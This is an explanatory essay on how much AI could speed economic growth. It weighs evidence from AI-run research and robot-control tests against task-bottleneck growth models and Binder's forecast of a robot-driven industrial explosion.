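Jones's model takes the list of research tasks as given, but a scientist who thinks better may need fewer experiments. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude give a measure of this. Claude designed small proteins meant to latch on to 15 target proteins, a common early step in making a drug. It worked for one or two days at a time with almost no human help, and two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 of its designs. Of these, 354 latched on to their targets, covering 14 of the 15.

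In a typical campaign 10% to 15% of designs work, so a laboratory has to test seven to ten for each success. Claude's designs required about four tests per success, and about three when it worked on one target at a time. On one target from a public competition, 40% of Claude's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the competitors'. Cognitive work therefore replaced some physical work, reducing the number of tests per success by a factor of two or three in general and about ten in the best case. That reduction is valuable, but even unlimited thinking cannot bring the number below one. Anthropic adds that laboratory testing still takes weeks, and that many delays in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science.

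Cognitive work is sometimes the slow part of a task. To check a newly made compound's identity and purity, a chemist runs it through two instruments, which takes a few minutes each, and then interprets the output. Claude did the interpretation in under 25 minutes and matched the laboratory's purity figure almost exactly. The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement, mostly because samples wait in a queue. AI could remove that kind of delay without doing any physical work.

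Machines can also do some of the physical work in a laboratory. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, cite studies in which AI agents planned and carried out chemical syntheses from start to finish. Laboratory benches suit automation because the equipment stays in place and the samples come in standard containers. Robots can run more experiments at once, but an automated laboratory would still have to wait for cells to grow, and a new medicine would still have to go through trials in animals and people, which can take years.

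Yoon and colleagues' discovery shows how far apart the two halves of research can be. In September 2026 they asked Claude, in a single brief, to look for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the search ran for 21.5 hours over 949 agent sessions without human input, scored 3,564 candidate families and produced 19 reports for people to review. One agent, reading raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside an unusual enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

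Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the virus turns the repeats into short RNAs. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active. Five weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), updated on October 28, still described the function as unknown. Five weeks is a short time in biology, and researchers who first noticed CRISPR's repeats in the 1980s needed about two decades to establish what they were for. That history also supports Jones, because most of those two decades went into finding out what the repeats did.

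Claude's share of the credit for the discovery is also disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that an expert at the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. Whoever deserves the credit, the search through the database took less than a day, but the experiments have not yet been done.

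### What faster research would do for growth

Small increases in the growth rate compound over time. Jones takes 1.8% a year as the long-run growth rate of productivity. His lowest result, a 1.44-fold speedup, raises it to 2.6%. After 150 years at that rate, people would be about 50 times as well off as today, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. He calls AI with this effect "economically meaningful" to distinguish it from transformative AI.

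Over a single decade, however, growth of 2.6% a year raises productivity by about 29%, compared with about 20% at 1.8%. If research were 2.25 times as fast, productivity would rise about 1.5-fold over the decade, which matches Barnett's lowest result. If research were ten times as fast, productivity would rise more than fivefold, and the shortage of physical labor would hardly matter.

Jones gives two reasons to think these figures overstate AI's effect. Ideas in many fields become harder to find as the easier ones run out, so a burst of progress tends to fade. And a breakthrough in one industry helps the economy less if others stand still, so AI would have to speed up research in most fields at once. A new way of building houses also has no effect until builders have learned it and manufacturers have made the parts. Research is therefore a slower and less certain way for an AI without a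 body to transform the economy than its supporters suggest, though it is still a better way than doing large amounts of office work if the elasticity is low.

### Fast growth before the remaining tasks bind

A shortage of physical labor may eventually limit the economy's growth rate, but only after many years of rapid growth. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* argues this using a modified version of a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. In Davidson's model, companies train ever larger AI systems, which can do a growing share of the economy's tasks until they can do all of them. In the modified version, automation stops permanently before it reaches every task. In the long run, the economy then grows only as fast as its slowest-improving task. Before that, each newly automated task adds to output and frees workers for the remaining tasks.

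| Highest share of tasks AI can do | Peak growth of world output per year | Time with growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | None |
| 40% | 12% | About 5 years |
| 60% | 23% | About 10 years |
| 80% | 44% | About 14 years |
| 100% | 85% | No end |

The model's starting assumptions date from the time of GPT-4, so its calendar dates matter less than the pattern. Barnett's 34% lies between the top two rows, which suggests that growth would peak at around 10% a year. That rate would be extraordinary by past standards but would last a few years at most. The decades of explosive growth in the lower rows require AI to do far more than remote work.

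A permanent ceiling may also be too pessimistic. Another version of the model assumes that half of all tasks need up to a million times more computing power than the rest, as might happen if robotics proved especially difficult. Growth then passes 10% a year about 16 years before AI can do everything, and peaks at 45%. This is far better than the result with a ceiling at 60%, because machines gradually take over the difficult tasks. However, this version assumes that automating manual work requires only more computing power.

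## The view that tasks left to people hold back the whole economy

Several growth economists expect much less from cheap cognitive work. They argue that a product is finished only when every step is finished, so the steps that machines can't do limit how fast it can be made.

### A heat pump from ore to repair

The table divides the cost of a heat pump, from mining the raw materials to the last repair, into 100 units. The figures are invented for illustration. "Thinking" covers design, planning, purchasing and sales, and "everything else" covers manual work, machines, materials and energy.

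| Stage | Thinking | Everything else | Does it stop without hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining the metals | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Making the compressor, pipes and circuit board | 5 | 16 | Yes |
| Designing the model | 7 | 1 | Only the testing of prototypes |
| Assembling it in a factory | 3 | 11 | Yes |
| Storing and delivering it | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Selling it and planning the system for a particular house | 10 | 1 | Only the measuring of the house |
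| Installing it | 3 | 15 | Yes |
| Servicing and repairing it | 3 | 6 | Yes, though remote diagnosis may save a visit |
| **Total** | **35** | **65** | |

If AI did all the thinking for free, a heat pump would cost 65 units instead of 100. The same resources would then produce 100/65, or about 1.5 times as many heat pumps. The gain could be larger only if AI also reduced the remaining 65 units of cost, for example by finding a design that needs less copper or takes half a day to install.

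Even the figure of 1.5 holds only if the 35 units are useful elsewhere in the chain. If the planners and sales staff stay at home, the number of heat pumps doesn't rise, because six of the eight stages have no more workers than before.

Michael Kremer built a theory of such chains in 1993. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that the theory is named after the O-ring, a rubber seal that turned brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the idea to the iPhone, which needs design, manufacturing, marketing, retail and customer service. He points out that if a business has 20 such links, making 17 of them infinitely strong may achieve little.

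### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries in which productivity grows fast, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving services grow. Suppose a heat pump takes ten hours to make in a factory and ten hours to install. If factories become ten times as productive and installation doesn't change, each heat pump takes one hour to make and ten to install, so the same workforce can supply 1.8 times as many. Installation now takes up 91% of the working time, up from half. Further progress in the factory hardly matters, since it can only save part of the one remaining hour.

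Fitters' pay also has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would leave for other jobs. Installation therefore becomes more expensive even though fitters are no better at it, an effect economists call *Baumol's cost disease*.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combine this effect with automation. (The two Joneses are Charles and Benjamin, whose model of research appeared in the previous section.) In their model, output needs a great many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. People do each task until a machine can, and machines do it from then on. Let β be the share of tasks that machines do, K the stock of machines and L the number of workers. At an elasticity of 0.5, the income of machines divided by the income of workers is

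(β / (1−β))² × L/K.

Automating more tasks raises this ratio. Adding more machines lowers it, because each machine earns less as machines become plentiful. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and there are two units of machinery per worker. The ratio is then ½, so workers receive two-thirds of all income. Later, machines do nine-tenths of the tasks and there are 162 units per worker. Output has grown 25-fold, but the ratio is still ½, so workers still receive two-thirds of all income while doing only a tenth of the tasks.

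Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay steady while capital's share of income settles at about a third. That could explain why a long history of automation has neither sped up growth nor wiped out wages. But the result depends on machines continuing to take over tasks. If automation stopped permanently at half of all tasks in this example, no number of extra machines could raise output more than 1.5-fold. An AI that never acquired a body would eventually face the same kind of limit, though the share of tasks it could automate might not be half.

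### Jones and Tonetti's model

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford, is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on the argument. They circulated the paper in January and revised it in March, and in both versions they warn that the numbers may change.

In their model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another. A firm replaces a worker when the machine costs the same as she does, so it gains nothing from the switch itself. It gains afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. In the March version, the difference has been at least 3.6 percentage points a year in American private business since 1950.

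Jones and Tonetti then calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, the country would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. This gives reason to doubt that AI would transform the economy if it kept getting better at thinking but never took up manual work.

The weakest part of the calculation is its measure of automation, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledged in January. They asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and to estimate how much of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, a step they call their "heroic measurement". By this count, machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, Jones and Tonetti could establish only that machines improve at least 0.1 percentage points a year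 faster than people.

### Infinitely good machines at some tasks

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at a fixed group of tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
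|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, if it is one-third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.4 |
| All cognitive work, if it is half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

At an elasticity of 1, every entry would be infinite. Jones and Tonetti assume cognitive work is half of labour's income, or a third of the whole economy. That is close to the 31% implied by Dingel and Neiman's 46% of wages. The result at an elasticity of 0.5 is nearly the same as Barnett's lowest figure because the calculations are similar.

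Their preferred elasticity was 0.5 in January but 0.3 in March, which cuts the gain from 50% to about 19% (the March text gives 18%). Conversable Economist reports that Charles Jones's later article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* treats cognitive labour as half of all inputs and again gives a gain of 19%. The formula produces that figure at an elasticity of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes to the model. The claim that free cognitive labour would add less than a fifth to output therefore depends on an assumption that changed twice in about half a year. It also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, output in the one-third row could be up to 1.5 times as high, which at an elasticity of 0.3 would raise the gain from 19% to about 78%.

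### Projections to 2060 and beyond

The full model adds research, in which automation helps produce ideas and ideas lead to more automation, so growth speeds up, but slowly. In January, Jones and Tonetti projected that output would be 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In March they lowered the 2060 figure to 13%, and in May Charles Jones put it at 15% in his slides. An extra 13% over forty years is about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) contrasts the January figures with the views of AI researchers and company heads, who expect a large effect within decades or even years.

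These projections assume that AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. Beyond this century, the model has three possible endings:

- **Machines take over every task.** Growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts this about two centuries away.
- **People keep a few tasks for ever.** The simulation uses 3%. Everything else becomes so plentiful that it costs almost nothing, so labour's share of income rises to 100%. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their tasks.
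- **People's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.** Capital goes on receiving somewhat more than a third of income, and growth keeps rising.

The three paths look almost the same for the next 75 years. Growth is slow in all of them because people still do so many tasks today, and what happens to the last few tasks makes no visible difference until much later.

The remaining tasks hold output back severely at such a low elasticity. Suppose people keep 5% of tasks and machines become infinitely good at the other 95%. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises only 3.6-fold. At 0.5 it would rise 20-fold, about as much as American income per person has risen since 1870. It is hard to believe that people with unlimited amounts of almost everything would find so few ways around the remaining 5%. The formula assumes the elasticity stays the same under conditions that nobody has observed.

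The tasks that stay with people need not be physical. Jones and Tonetti's examples are looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and negotiating a delicate business deal, which may require no physical skill. In the abstract of his article, Charles Jones adds that computers invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert. So the argument also applies to AI with a body, if people remain better at such decisions. However, Jones and Tonetti assume that machines first take over the tasks at which people are slow and expensive, and they justify this with Moravec's paradox. On that assumption, much of the remaining work would be manual.

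Tasks can also hold one another back within a job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Charles Jones attributes this to the many things they do besides reading scans. He expects wages to fall where AI takes over a whole job, as it may for Uber drivers.

### When the same model explodes

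Whether growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually explodes depends mainly on how strongly automation feeds back on itself. They approximate this feedback as

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1−σ)) / g.

Here h is how much people improve at their tasks each year (0.5%), x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the growth of total output (3%). If Φ is above 1, each round of automation leads to a larger one. Φ is just under 1 when x is 1.7% and the elasticity is 0.3, and about 2 when x is 4%, the rate in the computer industry.

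In the March version, Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. No real economy could have infinite income, so this result means only that growth exceeds what the model can describe. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the long-run American rate, so its dates are probably too early.

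Weak links therefore lead to slow growth only when automation is also slow. Roughly doubling the rate of automation turns the most moderate forecast in this literature into one of the most extreme.

### Bottleneck and accessory work

Some tasks can stay with people without holding back the economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its price. Growing food, producing energy, delivering goods and keeping order are likely examples. Work is *accessory* if the economy can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of it, at a price that stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests crafts, fine dining, literature and possibly academic economics as examples.

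Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Physical work is included, because the AI can control machines. Computers then eventually do all the bottleneck work, since leaving any of it entirely to people would stop growth. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + C),

where Q is the computing power available, C is the computing power needed to replicate what people do, and A is the output from each unit. People and computers now simply add to each other's output, so a shortage of people no longer limits what computers can produce.

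A worker's wage settles at the cost of the computing that could replace her. If a machine could rewire a house with £200 worth of computing and energy, customers would not pay an electrician more than £200 to do it. Wages then stop growing while the economy keeps growing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AI, because they could otherwise set up an economy without it and earn their old wages there. Restrepo concedes that this argument fails if AI uses up a finite resource that workers also need, which could well be land.

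Before that point, if inventors automate tasks one at a time, wages may drop suddenly in each trade once machines can do its work. People whose tasks take longest to automate would earn a large premium until machines can do those too. If manual work is automated last, electricians and carers would earn that premium.

### If physical work stays expensive to automate

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), a short note, changes one of Restrepo's assumptions. It assumes that physical tasks need far more computing than cognitive ones, and that no amount of computing is enough for some essential physical tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is 1, labour's share of income then settles at the weight of physical work in production instead of falling to zero.

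In Bara's numerical example, the two kinds of work have equal weight, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by 22% a year. Computers can do all the cognitive work after about 11.5 years, which reduces labour's share to a half, and the physical work after about 92 years, which reduces it to zero. So even a ten-million-fold gap only delays Restrepo's result. Labour keeps its half permanently only if some physical bottleneck can never be automated or computing power stops growing.

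The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. Restrepo's figures for the world's computing power imply growth of roughly 50% a year since 2007, and at that rate the 92 years would become about 45. But the example assumes a workforce of only half a million people, and replacing a larger one would take longer.

People in this example also do little to hold the economy back. While they do all the physical work and computers do all the cognitive work, output grows at half the rate of computing power, or about 10% a year. This result depends on the elasticity being 1. If it were lower, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which physical work grows, and labour would receive nearly all the income, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model when people keep a few tasks.

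### Hardware and software

In *Hardware and Software*, Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) start from the premise that producing anything takes a physical action, which needs energy, and instructions for it, which are information. They call whatever performs the action *hardware*, including muscles, machines and computers, and whatever supplies the instructions *software*, including human thought and computer programs. In their model, output is zero if either is missing, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1. Within each category, however, people and machines can replace one another.

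This supports the claim that thinking alone produces nothing, however good it is. If AI made software almost unlimited, hardware would limit output. But much of the hardware is already machines. Growiec and colleagues write that, as far as physical labour is concerned, "we have long gone the way of horses".

That is true of muscle power but less true of skill. Diggers replaced men who used shovels, but no machine has yet replaced the electrician who feels for a damaged cable under a floor. Growiec and colleagues' framework would presumably count the control of her fingers as information and therefore as software. If so, better AI could supply that skill too, and the scarce input would be robot bodies able to use it. Although they treat physical action as essential, Growiec and colleagues expect AI to automate production completely and growth to become about ten times as fast.

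### If machines take over the remaining tasks

All the forecasts of slow growth assume that people will keep the limiting tasks for a long time. Bayesian Investor replies that the elasticity stops mattering once those tasks no longer need human labour, so the argument should be about when general-purpose robots will arrive. The post predicts that they will arrive around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario. It also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

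This reply is right about the models. The table gives their results once machines can do all the limiting tasks.

| Model | Result | What then limits growth |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | Output rises in proportion to the stock of machines, and labour's share falls to zero | Saving and the building of machines |
| Jones and Tonetti | Growth explodes | Nothing in the model |
| Restrepo | Output grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does research | Computing power |
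| Bara | The same as Restrepo | Computing power |
| Growiec and colleagues | Production becomes fully automatic | The building of hardware, mainly computers |

The 2030 date has much weaker support. Bayesian Investor extends METR's measurements of AI on computer tasks to physical tasks without showing that the two progress together. Charles Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which was still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race between driverless vehicles.

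Robots would also expose other limits. For example, robots that could build and install heat pumps would still need copper. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be a limit, and Conversable Economist mentions land, natural resources and the slowness of organisations and politics.

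## The view that AI able to do all remote work will soon do manual work

Damon Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI able to do every remote job would soon take over manual work too, because it could learn to operate machines. In his view, robots could then run the mines, factories and building sites needed to make more robots, and physical output could double about once a year.

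Binder is a senior researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and has a doctorate in physics. He gives his calculations in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Other writers share his starting point but support it less fully. The blog Second Thoughts states that highly capable robots will follow "within a few years at most" once AI can handle most knowledge work. When a reader asked how plausible that was, the author admitted having little to say and called it an intuition, based partly on the recent success of language-model methods in robotics.

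### From a keyboard to a robot arm

Some remote jobs require an understanding of the physical world. A mechanical engineer has to picture how parts will fit and move, and an animator has to know how a body shifts its weight. Binder argues that doing every remote job therefore takes spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and learning on the job. A person with those abilities learns to operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months, and Binder expects the same of an AI.

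The AI would then need bodies, which Binder regards as ordinary engineering. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance because the arms could neither see nor think. Since the late 1940s, people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build underwater and perform surgery. So a well-controlled machine can do skilled work. Companies have built few general-purpose machines because they had no cheap way to control them.

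He also thinks robots don't need hands as good as ours. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. This is good evidence that intelligence can make up for a crude gripper, though hook users can still feel the pull of the cable and brace themselves with the rest of their bodies.

How much the argument proves depends on what counts as remote work. If remote work includes surgery performed through a robot in another city, an AI that can do all of it can control machines, so the conclusion is largely true by definition. But the usual estimates exclude such work. Dingel and Neiman left out jobs that involve handling objects, so an AI that could do all the jobs they counted, which account for 46% of American wages, might still be unable to use a robot arm. Binder accepts that such an AI is logically possible but thinks technical progress is unlikely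 to produce one.

### Whether the skills carry over

Early evidence was against this view. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen (2025) asked leading models to plan the machining of a part on a computer-controlled mill and lathe, and all of them did badly at the physical reasoning. He predicted a period in which AI would automate much white-collar work but leave many physical jobs largely unaffected.

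General models have improved greatly since then. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control robot arms directly, and it beat the best earlier system on their benchmark by 26 percentage points. Its success depended mainly on judging where things were. It did well when it only had to name the point the gripper should reach, and worse when it had to supply the path or the angle of each joint. It usually wrote code to calculate the angles. It also had trouble choosing its next movement before the current one had finished, which is close to what Binder means by real-time control. So spatial reasoning has carried over from desk work better than control has.

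Other tests support the same conclusion. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that even the best models scored under 50% when using real robot arms for table-top tasks with a limit of 40 moves. The models usually identified the right next step, and scored low mostly because they were slow and imprecise. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes a "persistent gap" between understanding a task and carrying it out reliably. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude programmed a robot dog by itself but, as Benzinga reports, couldn't control it accurately enough to push a beach ball back to its starting area.

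Large models are also too slow for work that needs quick adjustments of force, such as starting a bolt in its thread. Binder expects them to direct smaller, faster controllers. Wu and colleagues got their best results this way, with a specialised robot model proposing each movement and Astra correcting it. But developers train specialised models on recordings of robots at work, so some of the manual skill in such a system comes from practice with robots rather than from the ability to do remote work.

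The best scores reported by Leet and colleagues doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. Scores can't keep doubling for long on a scale that ends at 100%, but general models are clearly getting better at controlling robots along with other things, as Binder would expect. None of these results refutes him, because no current model can do all remote work.

They do show that an AI can be very good at mathematics and programming without having good motor control. AI could take over most desk jobs years before it acquired the quick reactions and lasting memory that Binder's argument relies on. He would then be right about an AI that can do *all* remote work, but the economy would still go through a long period in which cognitive work was cheap and manual labour was scarce.

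### The labour that robots would have to replace

Binder's argument concerns an economy that mostly makes machinery, materials, energy and buildings, and uses them to make more of the same. Waiters, lawyers and babysitters contribute nothing to this economy's growth, so the argument doesn't require robots to do every job. Binder used O\*NET's descriptions of occupations to work out what machines would need to do the remaining labour.

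| Work | Share of labour | What would replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that need no body, or that would no longer need doing | Over half | AI on a computer |
| Operating machines such as cranes | 6% | Sensors on the machine and an AI that sends the control signals |
| Reading instruments, measuring, inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones and small robots that carry them |
| Moving and handling things in factories | About 16% | Robot arms and wheeled robots |
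| Moving and handling things in the field, as on building sites | About 11% | Building machines with arms, mostly still to be designed |
| Moving and handling things in maintenance and repair | About 6% | Roughly human-shaped robots |

The bottom three rows add up to the 33% of labour that needs movement and dexterity. Factories account for about half of that, field work for 32% and maintenance for 18%.

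Factory work is the easiest to automate because engineers can arrange the building and the flow of parts to suit robots. An AI that could recognise and correct mistakes would also remove much of the expensive planning that robot arms need today. Maintenance is the hardest, since breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places. Binder's evidence on field work is thin. He has not gone through construction tasks one by one to see which a machine can already do, and relies on a general impression that the work still done by hand is coarse and heavy.

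Binder expects a few tasks to remain hard to automate. Machines can cut, strip and splice wire, but none can lay out a complete wiring harness, because cables have no fixed shape and move unpredictably. Work done by feel in places nobody can see into, such as plugging in a connector behind a flange, is even harder, because today's grippers have almost no sense of touch, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks considers essential to human dexterity. Binder guesses that if engineers had to automate everything now, they would fail at a few percent of the tasks.

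An electrician who feels for a damaged cable under a floor faces both of these problems. Binder proposes designing new factories to avoid them, with cable runs that a machine can reach and modules that robots swap out whole and repair on a bench. This should work in new plants but doesn't help with houses that are already standing, so the argument is much stronger for a new industrial sector than for repairs in existing towns. The argument also doesn't cover care homes, which aren't part of the economy he describes.

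### How fast an economy of machines could grow

Binder estimates growth using *input-output tables*, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel America would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points.

A fully automated economy that kept nothing for consumption would use some of its output as inputs, as carmakers use steel, and some to replace worn-out equipment. Everything left over could become new equipment. In symbols,

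x = Ax + (d + g)Bx.

Here x is yearly output, A is the amount of output used up in making each unit, and B is the equipment and buildings needed per unit of yearly output. d is the share of equipment that wears out each year, and g is the growth rate. With many industries, x becomes a list of outputs, A and B become tables with a row and a column for each industry, and d differs by type of equipment. The largest g at which every industry still gets what it needs is the economy's maximum growth rate.

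Suppose the economy makes only one good. Each unit uses up 0.5 units as inputs and requires 0.6 units of equipment, 8% of which wears out every year. If the rest of the output goes to replacing and adding equipment, then 1 = 0.5 + (0.08 + g) × 0.6, where g is the growth rate. This gives g = 0.5/0.6 − 0.08, or about 0.75 a year. With continuous compounding, output doubles in ln 2/0.75 years, or about 11 months. If production needed twice as much equipment, doubling would take about two years. If it needed the original amount but people consumed half of what was left after inputs and wear, doubling would take 22 months.

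The equation has no separate term for human labour because robots and computers do the work, and the economy makes them like any other equipment. Today, a company that doubled its factories would have nobody to staff the new ones. Binder argues that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing what wears out.

Binder assumes that inputs can't replace one another at all, so a factory with half as much steel makes half as many machines. This is stricter than the assumption in Jones and Tonetti's model, which gives slow growth. Binder's model still gives fast growth because its economy can produce more of every input, including workers.

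He applied the method to the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. The table gives how many years output takes to double. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
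| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Some output going to consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

So output doubles in about a year, or in under two years with construction delays, as long as nearly all of it is reinvested. These figures measure physical output, not GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries and finds similar rates in most of them.

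Other economists and forecasters get comparable results when they assume full automation. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year, though the world's robots most recently took six years to double. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* disputes the growth theory behind some similar forecasts and expects growth to be orders of magnitude slower. Objections about research apply less to Binder's argument, because the economy he describes grows by copying existing machines and needs no new ideas.

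The economy could not start at this pace, since it makes few robots today and few of the machine tools needed to build them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also models the build-up, in which the number of robots rises from near zero to tens of millions over the first few years. Energy is the slowest of the important industries to expand, and its output takes roughly four years to double and about two more to double again. With a year's construction delay and only 30% of output invested, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

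In the model, a planner directs investment as well as possible, and machines can do every job from the first day. Real investors would hesitate and make mistakes. But the world might already have many more robots by the time AI could run them. Four years therefore seems an optimistic but not absurd estimate of the time between AI that can do all the work and a doubling of physical production.

These calculations show what full automation would lead to, but not whether it will happen. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely one is. Binder partly agrees. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. They may be right, he says, but that is a claim about technology,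 not economics.

### A robot that pays for itself in six weeks

Binder estimates that a mass-produced humanoid robot would cost $30,000, reasoning that it uses much the same kinds of parts as a car. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

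The arithmetic is right. A week has 168 hours, so the robot does $5,040 worth of work a week and earns back its price in 5.95 weeks. But the calculation assumes that the robot is as fast as a person, that it always has something useful to do, and that electricity, repairs and computing cost nothing. The table relaxes these assumptions, and the figures below its first row are illustrative.

| Price of robot | Productive hours a week | Value of an hour's work | Running cost per hour | Time to pay for itself |
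|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 168 | $30 | $0 | 6 weeks |
| $30,000 | 100 | $30 | $5 | 12 weeks |
| $30,000 | 40 | $30 | $0 | 25 weeks |
| $100,000 | 80 | $15 | $5 | 2.4 years |

Even the robot in the bottom row is a reasonable purchase if it lasts five years. But a robot never pays for itself if it costs more to run than its work is worth, and today's general models can be that expensive. Leet and colleagues cite tests in which Astra succeeded at most of its manipulation tasks but needed tens of minutes and tens of dollars to do so. They also found that the lowest computing cost per completed step fell more than sixfold between July and October 2026, so running costs may not remain an obstacle.

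The six-week payback time would also be temporary, because competition would lower the price of robots' work once they were common. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the cost of replacing a worker at roughly 8% of today's wage. At that rate, an hour of work now worth $30 would be worth $2.40, and the same robot would take nearly a year and a half to pay for itself.

The growth estimate assumes that robots can do the work, but it doesn't depend on such a short payback. With factories keeping today's hours, output still doubles in 2.1 years, instead of 1.2, if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes. That tenfold increase would cover the case where a $30,000 robot replaces less than half a worker, rather than the roughly four he assumes.

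### Whether the methods of 2017 carry over

The tables from 2017 describe factories designed around human workers on American wages. Binder expects faster growth once companies stop designing them that way. Automated firms would not need offices, payroll systems or vehicles with cabs. Cheap robot labour would also make some old methods attractive again. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers uses less machinery per ton than a 2017 mill with five, and machinery is scarce in a fast-growing economy. He estimates that with such changes, output could double every four to eight months.

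This estimate is much less reliable than the one-year figure. Binder himself calls it a "grab bag of different effects", and most goods have changed too much since 1947 for a fair comparison. Its construction times also assume that AI eliminates the time spent on permits.

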